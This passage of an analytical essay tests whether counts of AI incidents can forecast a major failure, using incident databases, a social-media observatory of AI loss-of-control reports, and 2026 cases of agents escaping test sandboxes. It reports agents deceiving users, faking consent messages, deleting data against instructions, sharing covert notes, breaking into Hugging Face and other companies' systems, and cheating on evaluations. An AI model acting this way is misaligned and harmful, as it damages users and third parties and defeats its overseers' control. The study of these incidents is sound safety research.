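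The predicted date drifts as it does in the exponential example in the first section. A growing number of separate sources would also produce this pattern, as with the pooled earthquake faults. A major AI failure may still happen while incidents grow exponentially, but the count can't be used to predict when.

### What three totals can settle

A straight line through the first two inverse rates predicts 534 incidents for 2025, while steady exponential growth predicts 364. The actual total was 362, much closer to the exponential prediction, but the straight-line prediction is very sensitive to chance variation in the first two totals. A Poisson fit of a hyperbolic curve to all three years gives a failure date in early February 2027 and fitted totals of 158, 220 and 366, each within one standard deviation of the actual total. The three actual totals are only about twice as probable under the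 best exponential curve, which is weak evidence for exponential growth over hyperbolic growth.

The database's own *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incidents from August to October 2025, and the next roundup (Atherton, 2026) covers 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, and the latest roundup (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 from May to July. The total for the twelve months is 466. The exponential curve predicts about 470 and the hyperbolic curve about 610.

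This favours the exponential, but the comparison is rough. The roundups count incidents by the date editors added them, whereas the yearly totals appear to use the date the incidents happened. Like the analysts of Tungurahua's earthquakes, a small staff may also be unable to keep up with an acceleration. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) describes a tight budget and asks for money, partly to add new incidents. The nearly constant additions over the first nine months could reflect how fast the editors work as much as how many incidents there were.

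### Editorial batches and late entries

The jump to 148 partly reflects what the database's editors had been researching. In August 2026 Atherton, who edits the database, warned readers for this reason not to treat clusters in the latest batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election had prompted a closer look at the local press, and Atherton then collected earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase over the previous three months. An earlier batch has a similar Balkan cluster of four Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024, which the AI Incident Database (2026) lists with consecutive numbers.

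One report led to fifteen because the first event made people search harder. This resembles the feedback that the inverse-rate method needs, but the first event did not necessarily cause the others on the list, and some had happened months before it. An editor who follows up every surprising story this way could produce bursts of recorded incidents even if the rate of harm were constant.

Searching for older incidents also changes the totals for past years, as Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) note. Of the first 122 incidents in the August 2026 roundup, 37 date from 2025, four from 2024 and six from earlier years. Adding the 2024 and 2025 cases raises Stanford HAI's totals to 237 for 2024 and 399 for 2025, so three months of editorial work moved the forecast failure from April 2027 to December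 2026. The most recent year is usually the least complete, so its growth tends to look slower at first than it does later.

### The reporting funnel

Most AI harms never reach an editor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage funnel that a harm must pass through to be counted. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, a record must exist, and that record must reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

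Small changes at each stage multiply. If 80 percent of harms passed each stage, 26 percent would end up in the database. If the share at each stage rose to 86 percent, the count would grow by 54 percent, about as much as the AIID grows in a year, even if the number of harms stayed the same. Better detection can't raise the count forever, since no stage can pass more than 100 percent, but the real shares are probably low enough that it could still raise the count a lot.

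Counting incidents from news reports also favours certain kinds of harm. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral will probably be counted. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

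The automated monitor also groups articles about the same event only within a rolling window of four days, so lawsuits and anniversary articles can create new entries for old events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries had grown almost tenfold and cases threefold, though the case counts are too small to show a trend.

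### Is the OECD count flat?

Stanford HAI reports that both databases show a sharp rise over the years, but the OECD series looks almost flat over a shorter period. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, written partway through 2025, puts that year's average at about 330 incident reports a month. Stanford HAI gives an average of 326 for the six months ending in January 2026. January had a record 435, so the five months before it must have averaged about 304.

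The forecast depends heavily on which of these figures an analyst uses. The inverse rate rises slightly between the two averages, so a line through them gives no failure date, but a line from the five-month average to the January peak predicts failure in August 2026.

The monthly count may not have been flat, because the 330 may include hazards as well as incidents, whereas Stanford HAI counts only incidents. In spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. If the 330 includes hazards in the same proportion, there were only about 210 incidents a month, and the rise to 326 is about 55 percent.

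Later totals suggest the count has risen since January. By mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly 3,100 more than in the spring. If the mix of incidents and hazards stayed the same, that is about 390 to 490 incidents a month. But the OECD has been re-annotating entries from before November 2024 with its new method, which may have changed the total. Detection is therefore not constant in a series that spans this change.

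According to the OECD monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor's count can therefore rise simply because journalists write more about AI, though they may be writing more because people use AI more.

### Incidents per use

More users should produce more incidents even if AI is getting safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurance company, compares the growth of incidents with the growth of use. Its incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on matters such as content removals and banned accounts. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models. The table shows the overall result and three narrower comparisons.

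| Incidents | Use | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Combined index | 2023–25 | 3.8 times | 19 times | 20% of the start |
| AIID, generative AI only | Business spending | 2023–25 | about 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–25 | about 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation | ChatGPT messages | 2024–25 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

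Incidents per use fell in all four comparisons, so the method gives no failure date. On these figures, the AI count resembles the count for the hundred slopes in the first section, except that the risk per use fell instead of staying constant.

The size of the fall is much less certain. Business spending is a poor measure of exposure to deepfake scams, whose victims may never have paid for an AI model. The OpenAI comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company and shows a fall of only 12 percent in a year. However, moderation figures rise when a company gets better at finding violations, so the true fall may be larger. When Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two series at a time, it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception relied entirely on company disclosures, which hardly exist for 2023.

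Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have three yearly data points and a weak definition of an incident, and that their ratio does not measure how losses are distributed. They think the worst incidents have become more severe, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. The number of incidents per use could fall even as the worst incidents became more severe, just as a count of bursts barely shows that a fibre bundle is close to collapse.

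Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm per use for one problem, which they had also looked for in the databases: harmful chatbot responses to suicidal users. They took OpenAI's figure that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to all American chatbot users. By their estimate, such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 percent to a third.

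Harmful conversations appear to have fallen quickly in the second half of 2025, even though the year's total was 1.7 times that of 2024. OpenAI's tests suggest that about 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. A rough calculation from these rates gives about 600,000 harmful conversations in July and 130,000 in December, although the number of users was still growing. Updated models may have repaired much of the damage within months, which would break the method's condition of no repair.

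All of this depends on one company's assessment of its own models, extended to its competitors. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59 percent probability that exposure is rising while harm per use falls, and a 10 percent probability that harm per use is rising. In most of the remaining cases, the trend is too unclear to classify.

### Scams, fake videos and the missing single body

The incidents come from many unconnected people and systems. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents in the August roundup by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Another 19 involved errors such as invented citations in court filings, and 18 involved robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Only 11 were in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, although much agent misbehaviour probably never reaches the news.

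Reported incidents are also shifting away from technical failures. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify every AIID incident, the share of intentional incidents rose each year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by people rather than AI. The share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

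A fraudster who clones a celebrity's voice needs the system to work properly, so a thousand such frauds provide little evidence that a model is about to malfunction. They could still be relevant to a different kind of major failure, such as a fraud that brings down a bank, because it would share a mechanism with the smaller frauds. An analyst therefore has to choose the failure first and then count only the incidents that could lead to it, which leaves far fewer events. McGregor likewise urges people to be specific about incident types, and asks for measures of safety relative to use, such as deaths per mile travelled. The talk also says of misuse that "we are approaching an infinity", and scams may indeed become too numerous to catalogue, but no single system will break when that happens.

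### What mandatory reporting will change

Companies have little reason to volunteer details of their failures. A June 2026 article on the AI Incident Database site argues that product liability may make it harder for companies to collect incidents, though many record user complaints and bug reports. New laws will require reports of only a narrow range of events.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a small number of frontier developers. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
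- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The final version dropped the threshold of 100 victims and uses California's definition.
- The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

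Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also list China and South Korea among the places with such mandates. China's rule covers illegal content, so a count of reports under it would measure something very different from the severe events covered by California's law.

These laws will probably have little direct effect on the AIID and OECD totals. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither American law requires public disclosure, and EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports. Most deepfake scams and false citations fall outside the American definition. Some reports may lead to investigations that journalists cover, which would raise the news-based counts a little.

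If governments publish totals, the first few years will be hard to interpret. A new register starts at zero and grows as companies learn what they have to report, so its early inverse rates will fall whether or not safety changes. One event could also be reported in Brussels, California and New York, and adding the registers together would count it three times. Merging official reports with the AIID would make detection jump on the date of the merger.

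After a few years under fixed rules, though, an official register could be more useful for forecasting than a news count, because reporting would depend less on what interests journalists. The American definition mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, which are too rare and too serious to serve as small precursors. The important exception is that developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

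## AI loss-of-control reports on social media

Users of AI systems have no duty to report a model that deceives them, but many post screenshots. The Loss of Control Observatory collects these posts from X. It is run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The monthly count rose almost fivefold over the first five months of data, and from that rise the inverse-rate method predicts a failure on 27 March 2026. That date passed without a major failure, and in June the count was about half its earlier level.

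### From post to incident

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with a word for misbehaviour, such as "bypass" or "lie", or an expression of alarm. Posts also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers wanted transcripts and not just complaints. An inexpensive language model narrowed the 3,391,950 results to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each of those from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, which requires clear evidence of misbehaviour that an ordinary error does not explain as well.

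Scheming means that an AI system pursues a goal its user or developer did not want and hides this. The count also includes systems that did only one of these things. In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released the website, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. In another, an AI system that could not delete files by the usual route found a route that nobody had blocked.

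Several people often post about the same event. Of the 895 posts, 112 are about one incident, in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner told it to stop. The researchers' software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups in which the same product did the same kind of thing within 60 days. It wrongly merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data, so the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. The final count was 698 incidents.

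Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. They agreed with each other at 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. On this small sample, the scores are therefore about as consistent as human judgement.

### A forecast for 27 March

The first 32 days of the study produced 65 incidents, or 2.0 a day, and the last 32 days produced 319, or 10.0 a day. The inverse rates are 32/65 = 0.492 and 32/319 = 0.100 days per incident. The midpoints of the two periods, at the end of 27 October and of 24 February, are 120 days apart. The inverse rate fell by 0.392 in that time and had 0.100 left to fall, which takes

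120 × 0.100 / 0.392 ≈ 31 days

The line therefore reaches zero on 27 March 2026.

A line fits any two points, so the 88 days between the two periods are used as a test. A hyperbolic curve that matches the first and last totals predicts about 317 incidents for those days, and an exponential curve predicts about 416. The actual number was 314. Even if the exponential is refitted to all three totals, the hyperbolic curve fits clearly better. Matching the totals instead of the midpoints moves the hyperbolic curve's failure date to 30 March. An analyst in mid-March would have had a better statistical case for a failure date than the AI Incident Database has ever provided.

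The forecast failed almost at once. The curve predicted about 216 incidents between 13 and 21 March, and about 216 more in the next four and a half days. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that CLTR published on 28 August, puts the March peak at 10.5 incidents a day. If that is a 30-day average, like the August figure that Sina compares it with, the count fell below the curve within a day or two of the study's end.

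The exponential curve's prediction was also far off. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimated that incidents grew about 47 percent a month, though they did not offer this as a forecast. Extending that growth to July gives about 1,900 incidents for the month, but the observatory recorded 306.

### Was July a record?

The table combines the study's figures with the later ones in Sina's report. The row for the middle of the study comes from subtraction.

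| Period | Incidents | Incidents a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 | 11.8 hours |
| 13 November – 8 February | 314 | 3.6 | 6.7 hours |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 | 2.4 hours |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 | 4.6 hours |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 | 2.4 hours |
| 9 July – 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 | 2.1 hours |

In late August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that July's count was almost double June's. July may have been the highest calendar month so far, but its daily rate was no higher than in the study's last 32 days. The record was set in the 30 days to 7 August, which averaged 11.3 incidents a day, compared with 10.5 in March. Over 30 days the difference is about 23 incidents, and two such totals would typically differ by about 26 by chance alone. The summer peak was therefore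 roughly level with March's, and July's increase looks large mainly because June was low.

A straight line through the inverse rates for June and July reaches zero on 20 August. When CLTR published its figures after that date, it still described most of the incidents as not having caused significant harm.

The total of 1,664 incidents is harder to interpret because the period it covers is unclear. Sina's headline assigns them all to 2026, and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) also gives more than 1,600 "so far in 2026". But the body of Sina's article gives only an end date, 9 August, so the total could instead run from October, when the study's data start. Reports also differ on when the observatory began. Sina says it was founded in February 2026, while The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) says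 it monitored posts from November.

The average rate after March was lower than the 10.0 incidents a day at the end of the study, whether the total starts in October or in January. If it starts in October, it includes the study's 698 incidents, which leaves 966 for the next 150 days, or 6.4 a day. If it starts in January, it includes at least the 319 incidents from the study's last period, which leaves at most 1,345, or 9.0 a day.

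This comparison assumes that the method stayed the same, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the press reports. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine language models as scorers, the models' agreement with the human verdict ranged from fair to substantial, so a different scorer could change how many posts score 5. The search terms also include product names such as "openclaw" and "moltbot", so detection would not stay fully constant whether or not the list was updated. A list frozen in March would miss products launched since then, and an updated list would find more incidents than the old one.

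### Waiting times

The average wait between incidents fell from about 12 hours to 2.4 hours during the study, then rose to 4.6 hours in June and fell again in July. These averages are the daily counts in another form, and they measure the time between posts rather than between events. People kept posting about one case, in which Claude deleted a user's home directory, for up to 90 days after the first post.

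The variance of the daily counts around the fitted exponential trend was 1.8 times what independent events would produce, so incidents came in mild clusters. Such clustering would be expected if incidents set off further incidents. Under the hyperbolic curve, each incident would have to raise the rate of later ones by about 0.3 percent.

An AI system that deletes one user's files probably does not raise the chance that another system will misbehave. Publicity more plausibly links the reports, as it did for the Kosovo entries in the AI Incident Database. Someone who reads about the lost emails may post about a similar experience, which deduplication does not remove because it is a separate incident. Thousands of people trying a new model or agent framework in the same week could also cause a cluster of reports. In either case, the incidents would not themselves make a major failure more likely.

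### What the scores measure

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so it is not a measure of size, even though the counts resemble a size distribution with few large events. The scoring model's instructions state that a well-documented minor incident should score higher than a dramatic claim without evidence. A clearer screenshot can therefore raise the score of the same event.

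The incident that scored 8 did less damage than some others in the study. An AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking the maintainer. Its behavior was strategic and well documented, but two other incidents were more harmful. An Amazon coding agent deleted and recreated part of a system, causing a 13-hour outage. A lawsuit alleges that a chatbot validated the delusions of a user who went on to commit a murder-suicide. Only one incident scored 8, so both of these must have scored 7 or less.

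If the scores followed a power law on a logarithmic scale, such as earthquake magnitude, the number of incidents would fall by the same factor with each one-point increase in the minimum score. Here the number falls by a factor of 3.8 from "5 or more" to "6 or more", then by factors of 6 and 30 over the next two steps. But the researchers told the model that scores of 7 and above should be uncommon and that a 9 should be exceptionally rare, so the steep drop at high scores may reflect those instructions more than AI behaviour.

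A monthly series of the scores could still be useful. In rock, a growing share of large cracks can be a sign of approaching failure, and a growing share of high scores might similarly indicate more serious misbehaviour. About 4.3 percent of the study's incidents scored 7 or more. At that rate, July would have about 13 such incidents, and chance would often move the number by three or four. A doubling to 26 would stand out, but a rise to about 20 would be borderline. The first month of the study would have only about three, too few for a baseline.

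CLTR thinks the incidents are getting worse. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, passes on the claim that the share of cases with more serious consequences has grown. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* mentions worsening deception and misalignment. Neither gives a figure, so readers cannot tell whether the change is larger than chance would produce. In some disturbing cases from the summer, agents inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, and one imitated its user's writing style to fake an instruction to delete a directory of source code.

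The observatory already has most of what it would need for a better test. Its scoring model rates harm separately, on a scale from none to catastrophic, and records whether the evidence is a screenshot or a link to the original chat. A monthly count of reports at each harm level, limited to one kind of evidence and scored by one model throughout, would be much closer to a real size distribution. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives 44 incidents separate ratings for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and for what it did to avoid detection. CLTR's score combines the two, and 25 of the 44 incidents involve both. The catalogue is too small for a monthly trend, but its ratings are easier to interpret than CLTR's score.

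### Why the count rose

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last periods. On the same platform, posts that passed the first filter, which may or may not describe a credible incident, rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI misbehaviour, or more complaints about AI in general, therefore cannot account for the whole increase in incidents.

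These comparisons do not control for use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that they have no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. They say the increase could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report, and a greater tendency to misbehave. OpenClaw and new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI came out during the five months. An agent with access to files can delete them, which a chatbot in a browser usually cannot, so a move from chatbots to agents would produce more incidents even if the underlying models behaved no worse.

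Growth in AI use might explain some or all of the 4.9-fold rise in incidents. In the insurance-led comparison by Trout and colleagues, business spending on AI models grew 25-fold in two years, or roughly 1.7-fold every 120 days at a constant pace. If agent use grew only that fast, incidents per use rose. If it grew fivefold, which is possible so soon after the launch of a popular framework, incidents per use stayed about the same. Only the companies have the data on agent-hours by product that would settle the question.

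Changes in reporting are just as hard to measure. The share of filtered posts that reached a score of 5 rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. That could mean that models misbehaved more often, or that more users had learned to post the transcript instead of describing what happened. News coverage of the study, such as TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026), had begun by 31 March and may have encouraged others to post. The summer's reports of models breaking out of their test environments, which OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) summarises, may have had the same effect. According to InternetUA, the observatory warns that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems openly.

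The incidents also involve many systems, including Claude, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Kimi, each running in separate conversations for separate users. Companies change these systems after failures. The coding company Replit, for example, had to update its agent after it attracted wide attention for misbehaving in 2025. The inverse-rate method needs a single body, and a single version of one model would fit that requirement better. The scoring model records which AI systems appear in each post, so CLTR could draw a separate line for each system. But most of those lines would be based on few incidents, and companies usually replace a version within months.

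### The near-miss argument

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that minor misbehaviour can be a leading indicator of serious incidents, as near misses are in aviation. If agents increasingly ignore instructions or acquire access they should not have, the risk of a serious incident may be rising even if none has occurred yet. They do not predict when a major failure will happen.

The best reason to accept this is that harm depends on what an agent can reach as well as on how it behaves. Most of the agents in the study worked with code and data, where backups often limited the damage. An agent that gets around a block to delete files might also get around one while managing a power grid, where the result would be far worse. In this respect the minor incidents share a mechanism with the feared major failure, and people can track the growth in agents' access.

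The study also contains evidence against a shared mechanism. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found it hard to attribute the more severe harms to scheming, because a misunderstood instruction could also explain them. One agent, asked to clear a cache, wiped a user's entire drive. Better models may make fewer such mistakes while becoming more capable of deception, so the total number of incidents could fall while those relevant to a deliberate loss of control increase. Counting each mechanism separately would help, although the researchers acknowledge the two are often hard to tell apart.

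In aviation, incident rates were a poor guide to passenger deaths, even though airlines count their flights and investigators trace near misses to a cause. Posts on X about AI incidents come without a full investigation or a count of how often the AI systems were used.

None of the 698 incidents was catastrophic, but this puts only a loose limit on the chance of an incident becoming a catastrophe. If that chance was the same and independent for each incident, it could still have been as high as about 1 in 230, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At the summer's rate of 11.3 incidents a day, a chance that high would produce a catastrophe every three weeks on average, so the true figure is presumably much lower. The limit also applies only to agents with the access they had at the time, and may not hold for agents that control more important systems.

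Users can post about a deception only if they notice it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that increasingly sophisticated concealment could be a warning sign that users will soon be unable to detect scheming. If that happened, the observatory's count would fall and the inverse-rate line would turn upwards, as it does when engineers stabilise a slope. To distinguish undetected scheming from a real decline, researchers would need records that do not depend on users, such as the companies' own logs of what their agents did.

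## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Companies log what their AI agents do, so they can find misbehaviour that users never notice. In the summer of 2026, several companies learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The most serious case, an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, happened in July, just after the social-media count had fallen to half its March level.

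### From a message board to Hugging Face

Companies measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack a target inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates when the company's agents got out.

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.
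- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet through the same service.
- **4 July:** Heavy activity by the agents knocked the service out. The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the notes, and the tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and regained access to the internet.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Over the following days they widened their access and obtained some private data.
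- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 to 21 July:** An alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity. It connected this to Hugging Face a day later and made its involvement public the day after that.

OpenAI let outside investigators study the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also compromised accounts at four other companies.

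### Break-ins at other companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Within a day or so, the reviewers found six runs in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

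In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. After finding it, the company had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than four unconnected incidents would be.

*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, also documented 19 actions by one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model during testing. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN, August; *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian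 Express, September).

### Major failure or precursor?

The intrusion into Hugging Face was far more serious than a deleted home directory. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. But the published accounts describe stolen credentials and limited private data, far below the threshold of 100 victims or a billion dollars in damage in the early version of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which makes it a precursor.

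Seismologists had the same problem with Loma Prieta, which could be the final earthquake or a step towards a larger one. The July 2026 intrusion could be counted as the major AI failure someone had forecast for that month, or as an early sign of one forecast for 2027. Unless forecasters define beforehand how severe a failure must be to count as major, they can make nearly any date look right.

### What accelerated beforehand

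No public incident count gave a useful warning. The social-media count was low in June, and the AI Incident Database did not publish its larger batch for May to July until August.

Agent activity did surge in one public record. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, summarises a report on agents that began posting to a dormant German wiki on 24 May. A moderator deleted their posts on 2 June. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July. If they made at least ten times as many edits per day in the busy week as in the first three weeks, an inverse-rate line would have put the failure at around 21 June. Instead, the edits stopped, and the intrusion into Hugging Face came almost three weeks later. tbreak describes the two episodes as separate, so even a better-timed forecast would have been right only by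 chance.

The message board fits the method better because it was a single system with feedback. Each agent that joined posted its discoveries, which gave other agents more reason to use the board. METR counted over 50 agents and more than a thousand messages within hours of the first post, and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The message rate peaked on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began.

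But the acceleration lasted only about three days, and the load was not steady because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The rate then fell at least partly because many agents' runs ended on 12 July. An automatic monitor might have raised an alarm in time, but OpenAI's alert came a week after the peak. The earlier clean-up would also have distorted any message count, because wiping the first board reset the total to zero just before the worst part began.

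A single observation might have been more useful than any of these rates. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed both the message board and the unintended internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant. If agents that are meant to be isolated are exchanging notes, they have already got past one safeguard. One such case is enough to ask, as nuclear regulators do, what else would have to fail for a serious accident to happen.

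### Cheating during training

The training records contain the best candidate for a real precursor. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. During that run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission, and training then reinforced some of this behaviour.

A model in training is a single system in which small events make further ones more likely. Suppose that each rewarded cheat raises the model's chance of cheating by a fixed percentage. The share of runs with cheating then follows Voight's relation with α = 2, but its growth has to level off because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. The date at which the inverse-rate line reaches zero would therefore mark roughly when cheating becomes common. That could be useful to know, even though it is not the date of a break-in.

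OpenAI reports that the rates rose but did not test which curve they followed. It measured them only after the intrusion, with a monitor it had improved in hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. A company would need to run such a monitor with fixed settings throughout training to find out whether the rise is visible early enough to serve as a warning.

Some experimental evidence suggests that cheating in training and break-ins share a mechanism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 tasks they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the attacked systems, so the result may not fully apply to real ones. Still, none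 of the public incident counts has comparable evidence that the minor incidents it records lead to a major failure.

### Searching old logs

After July, companies learned of many incidents that had happened months earlier. The table gives five examples, including two from *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
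| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | September |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model spends money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | October |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July | 16–21 July |
| OpenAI grading model tries to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

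The delay shrank from about seven months to at most ten days, so detection did not stay constant. A count by disclosure date would show a burst in the autumn, though most of those events happened in the spring and early summer.

OpenAI's disclosure page shows how large this effect can be. On 16 September, the company published six incident reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour. All six incidents dated from the previous six months, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. A month later Forlini counted 19 incidents on the page, but most of them had happened in May or June.

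The pattern changes when the same incidents are sorted by the date they happened, with a cluster just before the July intrusion and fewer since. Investigators were looking for the background to that intrusion and probably searched those months most thoroughly, so the cluster may not be a real build-up. The later decline could mean that new safeguards worked, or that some recent incidents have not been found yet. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, so a decline that persists will be better evidence of improvement than one seen only in older logs.

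Outsiders began searching too. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were small, and many remain unconfirmed. The search spread much like the search for Kosovo's election videos. Known incidents therefore rise after a large event partly because the event prompts people to look for them. Many of the newly disclosed incidents happened before the large event, so they were not aftershocks of it.

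### One incident or 70,000 messages

Mills reported that by 26 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would find problematic. These included failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused harm. A list that once contained a handful of break-ins could therefore grow a thousandfold just because it began to include less serious events.

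The unit of counting matters as much as the threshold. The Hugging Face intrusion could count as one incident, 700 agents or 70,000 messages. The AI Incident Database files a case under an earlier entry if both have the same causes, harms and AI system, so a repeat of the intrusion might not raise its total. The unit is also unclear for the AI Security Institute's 19 actions, since Anthropic describes its own model's part in them as a single incident.

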